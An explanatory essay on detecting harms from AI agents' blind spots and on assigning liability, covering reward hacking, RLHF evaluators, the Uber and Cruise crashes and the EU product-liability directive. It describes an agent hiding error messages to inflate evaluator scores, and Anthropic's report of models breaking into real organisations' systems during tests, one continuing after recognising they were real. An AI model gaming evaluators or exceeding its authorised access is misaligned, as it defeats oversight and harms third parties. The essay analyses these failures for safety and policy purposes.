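Penalising an agent in training for actions it should not take may not be enough to teach it to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained agents on examples of such actions, but none learned to ask about ambiguous contacts in new tasks. A negative example rules out one action without showing the agent what to ask instead. The paper cites earlier work in which agents learned from examples of clarifying conversations how to deal with vague requests.

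A list of permitted changes catches an agent that oversteps its instructions, but not one whose authorised action has a hidden consequence. In the equipment example, the user asked for both assignments, so both would be on the list. The workflow lowered the employee's clearance, so a check of the agent's own changes would find nothing wrong. To catch that harm, the evaluator has to compare the whole database before and after the task and know which differences matter.

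## Detecting the harm and deciding who answers for it

A penalty needs an observer who notices the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Anyone who came home could see what had happened, but a penalty based on the robot's own record of a completed cycle would probably have been zero.

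### When not looking pays

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it could earn the full reward by closing its eyes. The designer wants a clean office but bases the reward on the robot's view, which is partial, imperfect and under the robot's control. Indirect measures have a similar weakness. A designer might notice that the robot normally cleans more when it uses more bleach, and so reward bleach use. The robot could then earn more by pouring bleach away.

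The driving agent would have the same incentive. In the earlier example, it could use 0.5 points for a radio query that reveals whether a white vehicle is an ambulance, and an agent that always checked earned 9.42 points per vehicle. Suppose the developer deducts the penalty only when the agent's log shows that it drove fast past an ambulance. An agent that never checks has no ambulances in its log, so it can always drive fast and earn 10 points per vehicle, and no increase in the penalty would make checking worthwhile.

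An outside observer restores the incentive, but only in proportion to how much it notices. If ambulance crews report a share d of the cases in which the agent blocks them, an agent that never checks and always drives fast earns

10 − 0.01 × d × P,

where P is the penalty. Checking is better when d × P is above 58. If the crews report only one case in ten, the penalty therefore has to exceed 580, compared with 58 in the earlier example.

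The designer could count every area the cleaning robot has not inspected as dirty, so that the robot would lose points if it stopped looking. This works only for mess that the robot's camera can show, so somebody other than the robot has to check for anything else.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Detecting harm often depends on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a system's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what this teaches a system when the evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command that discard all error messages. A failed installation then leaves the same clean log as a successful one, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart.

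To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that half of all installations fail. A success is worth 10 points to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2 because the user can fix it, and a hidden failure is worth −10. When the log is clean, the evaluator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the installation worked, so it gives the installation 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points.

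| What the agent does | True average value | Evaluator's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages visible | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 | 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 |
| Hides error messages | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 | 8 |

Training on these scores teaches the agent to hide errors, whether or not anything in the agent resembles an intention to deceive.

The evaluator's score always equals the true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If training finds behaviour that scores at least as well as the best behaviour but is worth less, then the overestimates must have grown or the underestimates must have shrunk. The paper defines a failure for each case:

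- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent gets a higher score by making the evaluator overestimate it more. Hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 9 points, because the evaluator values half of the installations at 8 instead of −10.
- **Overjustification:** the agent gives up real value to make the evaluator underestimate it less. Suppose the agent can't hide errors, but the evaluator doesn't know this and still gives a success 8 points instead of 10. The agent could print a long demonstration of the result, which wastes half a point of the user's time on every run. Its score would rise from 3 to 3.5 while its true value fell from 4 to 3.5.

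Making the evaluator more suspicious does not necessarily help. If it assumes that half of all clean logs hide a failure, it gives a clean log 0 points, which is the correct average for an agent that hides errors. But an agent that leaves errors visible now scores 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1, so hiding them still scores higher. The evaluator needs evidence to distinguish a clean log that hides a failure from one that records a success, such as a copy of the command or a test of whether the program starts.

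### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (2025) gives evaluators some of the missing information by showing them a simulation of what happened next before they judge. In the installation example, the evaluator would learn that the program does not start. The scores would then match the true values of 4 and 0, and training would favour the agent that leaves its errors visible.

The paper tested the method on AI consultants, with simulations of three advisory tasks and with human participants. Training with hindsight significantly improved users' outcomes compared with training on immediate feedback, while keeping their satisfaction high. Satisfaction alone would not have been good evidence that the advice helped, because users can be pleased with advice that later turns out badly. There was also evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another.

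A single simulated outcome may be too simple when consequences develop in several stages, so the paper proposes simulations that adapt to the situation and to the user's actions. The simulation can also have blind spots. If it leaves out ambulances, evaluators will approve of the driving agent, and hindsight will only make them more confident.

### Tracing a harm to a blind spot

When a deployed system does harm, investigators need to find out whether a blind spot caused it before anyone decides what to penalise or repair. They can work through four questions:

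1. What did the sensors record? If they recorded no trace of the feature that mattered, the input was missing.
2. How did the system classify what they recorded, and what did it predict? The logs may show that it discarded the feature or gave it the wrong meaning.
3. What other information could the system have obtained, for example from another sensor, its own recent past or a question to a person?
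4. Would a system that perceived the feature have acted differently? If not, the blind spot did not cause the harm, even if there was one.

The last question is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. Investigators usually have to answer it by running a simulation or by looking at how another system or a person would have acted. Three recent cases show how much the answers can differ.

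### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

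The sensors had recorded her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
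| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two features of the design explain these errors. Uber had not designed the system to consider people who cross away from a crosswalk. And whenever the system reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it kept discarding the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

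The system had already observed the information it needed, so no extra sensor was necessary. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. In the terms used earlier, that history was a discarded feature, not a missing input.

A system that had predicted her path correctly would probably have avoided the crash. Uber's software allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 miles per hour. It was that far from her 2.1 seconds before impact, and by then the system had already been tracking her for 3.5 seconds.

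Volvo, which built the car, also simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be too favourable. Uber's set-up switched off Volvo's system whenever Uber's was driving, because the two companies expected the radars to interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

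The blind spot only partly explains the crash, because the system's braking rules were also at fault. When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only when it could prevent a collision completely. Better perception would have made these rules irrelevant in this crash, but training the system to recognise pedestrians would not have changed them.

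The car also had an operator whose job was to watch the road. She looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

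These findings do not settle who should pay. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law does not allow its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. The order in which it ranks the causes also depends on what Uber expected of the operator. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and relied on a person to make up for its shortcomings, so the operator's inattention was one of the risks that Uber had to manage.

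### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

The first impact and the dragging need separate explanations. To explain the dragging, Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore moved the car out of traffic, a sensible response to many minor collisions, when it should have kept the car still. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that one of the side cameras had recorded the woman's legs, which gave some evidence of where she was, but that the system did not track them.

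Other information was available too. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A system that recognised a person under the car should have stayed where it was, and Cruise's recall changed the software to keep cars stationary in similar crashes. There is therefore a stronger case for blaming a blind spot for the dragging than for the first impact, which began with another driver.

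The crash also shows that a regulator, like the evaluator with the clean log, can miss harm if it sees only what a company chooses to report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said that the company had not shown it the footage of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. In 2024, the federal regulator imposed a 1.5 million dollar penalty on Cruise because its crash reports had left out the dragging.

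### Models that took real targets for simulated ones

In the next case, the models had a false belief about the whole situation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target, and the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. They initially treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

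Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. It continued each time. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered.
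- An internal research model treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that one was real and stopped.

The four questions lead to a different answer for each model. The research model stopped when its false belief changed, so that belief explains most of what it did. Mythos 5 had the evidence but explained it away, which resembles an unused feature more than a missing one. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising the truth, so ignorance cannot explain the later part of its runs. Anthropic attributes this to the model's assumption that attacking real systems was part of the challenge, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

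The people who wrote the prompt and configured the test caused the false belief, so much of the blame moves from the models to them. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right aims, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed. This is the company's own account, published while it was still discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

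The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed the harm until 24 July, when Anthropic found it in a review of 141,006 test runs prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything. Without the review, there would have been no penalty for the models and no claim against the company.

### Making the developer pay for finding out

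The harm to the three organisations is the same whatever the models believed. Legal liability determines whether anyone must compensate such victims. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares how liability rules affect incentives to reduce risk, who bears the risk, and administrative costs. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it failed to take due care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm however careful it was.

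A rule that covers only the risks a developer knew about can reward ignorance. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new self-driving car has the ambulance blind spot. If it does, the cars will cause 20 million dollars of harm. A search that would certainly reveal the problem costs 1 million, and the repair costs 2 million. With a search, the expected total cost is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 million. Without one, it is 0.2 × 20 = 4 million. Who pays depends on the rule:

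| Rule | Developer's expected cost without a search | Developer's expected cost with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known risks | 0 | 1.4 million |
| Strict liability | 4 million | 1.4 million |

Under the first rule, the developer saves money by not looking, like the robot that closes its eyes. Under strict liability, the developer saves 2.6 million by looking. The search reduces the other expected costs from 4 million to 0.4 million, so it is worth up to 3.6 million to the developer. It is worth the same to society, so the developer has no reason to search too much.

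*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) as showing that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the socially optimal amount of information and take the optimal amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule. A court might ask only whether the developer dealt properly with the risks it knew about, or it might also ask whether the developer should have searched for risks. The second version can remove the reward for ignorance, but it requires the court to judge which searches were reasonable.

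A negligence rule can also encourage too much searching, as Kaplow and Shavell argued in another paper from 1992. Suppose the 2-million repair only reduces the harm from 20 million to 5 million, and a court treats any developer that fails to make the repair as negligent. A developer that finds and repairs the fault owes nothing for the remaining 5 million. Before the price of the search, searching reduces the developer's expected cost from 4 million to 0.4 million, a gain of 3.6 million, but reduces society's only to 0.2 × (2 + 5) = 1.4 million, a gain of 2.6 million. The developer would therefore pay 3 million for a search worth 2.6 million to society.

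A driving agent cannot acquire a new sensor however many points it loses, so it makes sense to penalise the developer financially as well. The developer can buy the sensor, pay for a search for what the agent cannot perceive, or keep the car off the road.

### Objections to strict liability

Some risks are impossible to discover in advance, so no payment can induce a developer to find them. The economists Bajtelsmit and Thistle quote Kaplow and Shavell's observation that accuracy in assessing harm cannot influence injurers who did not know, when they acted, how much harm they might cause. Making the developer pay in such a case would compensate the victim but would not have prevented the harm.

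However, a developer can often respond to a risk without knowing what form it will take. It can release the system to fewer users at first, monitor it more closely or prepare to withdraw it quickly. Strict liability rewards all of these measures. Later discoveries are also more useful for software than for many products, because a developer that learns of a blind spot from the first accident can update every copy before the next one. And if undiscoverable risks are exempt, a court must decide which risks were discoverable, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence.

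Insolvency is a more serious problem for the economic argument. If the developer in the example has only 5 million in assets, it can't pay more than that for a harm of 20 million. Its expected liability without a search is 0.2 × 5 million = 1 million, which is less than the 1.4 million it would spend if it searched, so it doesn't search. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the largest harms.

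Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and insurers could demand tests before agreeing to cover a system. But insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to investigate its system. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when injurers can insure, information can have a negative private value under both strict liability and negligence. An uninformed developer pays a premium based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its system is dangerous and face a much higher premium. A risk-averse developer may therefore prefer not to know, especially if the information would do little to reduce the harm.

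Their model assumes perfect courts, a competitive insurance market and risk-averse injurers. The last assumption fits a small company better than one with many products. They also note that insurers can raise the premium after a claim, so insurance does not completely remove the incentive. Where liability and insurance are too weak, a regulator can require the search before release, if it knows what to ask for.

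The remaining objection to strict liability is that it will make developers too cautious. A self-driving car may prevent ten deaths for every two it causes. The developer must pay for the two, but earns money from preventing the ten only as far as customers pay for the extra safety, and pedestrians who benefit pay nothing. A developer might therefore delay a product that would save lives, much as the driving agent slowed down for every van when the penalty was large enough.

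The strength of this objection depends on how much of the benefit goes to people who do not buy the product. If most of it goes to buyers, the price can cover the expected compensation, and a product whose price cannot cover it may not be worth selling. If much of it goes to others, a subsidy or a limit on damages could correct the imbalance, but a limit also reduces the incentive to search, as insolvency does.

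### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products, with an exception for undiscoverable defects. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) has "after 9 December" because the EU did not correct the date until May 2026.

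The new directive defines software as a product. Under recital 13, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, according to *EU* (2024), a notice from the regulatory information service DataGuidance. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The victim does not have to be a customer or prove that the manufacturer was careless. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car could claim, and the manufacturer's liability would not shrink just because another driver had contributed to the crash, though it could if the pedestrian was also at fault.

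Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property they use only for professional purposes and data they use for any professional purpose. Companies like the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered would have to rely on other laws.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be very hard if a blind spot is visible only in a system's internal records, so the directive lets courts help. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely.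 The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A developer that keeps good records of what its system perceived will be better able to do so.

The exception for undiscoverable defects is usually called the development risk defence. The manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. If a few test drives past an ambulance would have revealed the blind spot, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that it never tried them. Evidence that it followed ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard described earlier, would show how it had searched but not that the defect was undiscoverable.

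The relevant knowledge may also include what researchers learn after release. The defence depends on knowledge at the time of release or while the manufacturer controlled the product, and a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that still updates its software may therefore be unable to rely on the defence once a new method could reveal an old defect. It also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

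The defence can still reward ignorance that the whole industry shares. No single company gains by ignoring a search method that already exists, but each has less reason to pay for inventing a new one, because it would make undiscoverable defects discoverable. Strict liability without the defence would give developers a reason to fund that research.

EU countries can choose to hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects. Those that already do may keep their rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg imposed this liability for all products. Other countries may introduce it only for specific categories of product, and must show that doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. On most other points, national laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the new directive.

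Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive allows but does not require them to use or set up compensation schemes for victims who receive nothing because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. It will therefore still depend on the country whether victims of an undiscoverable blind spot, or of a bankrupt developer, receive compensation.
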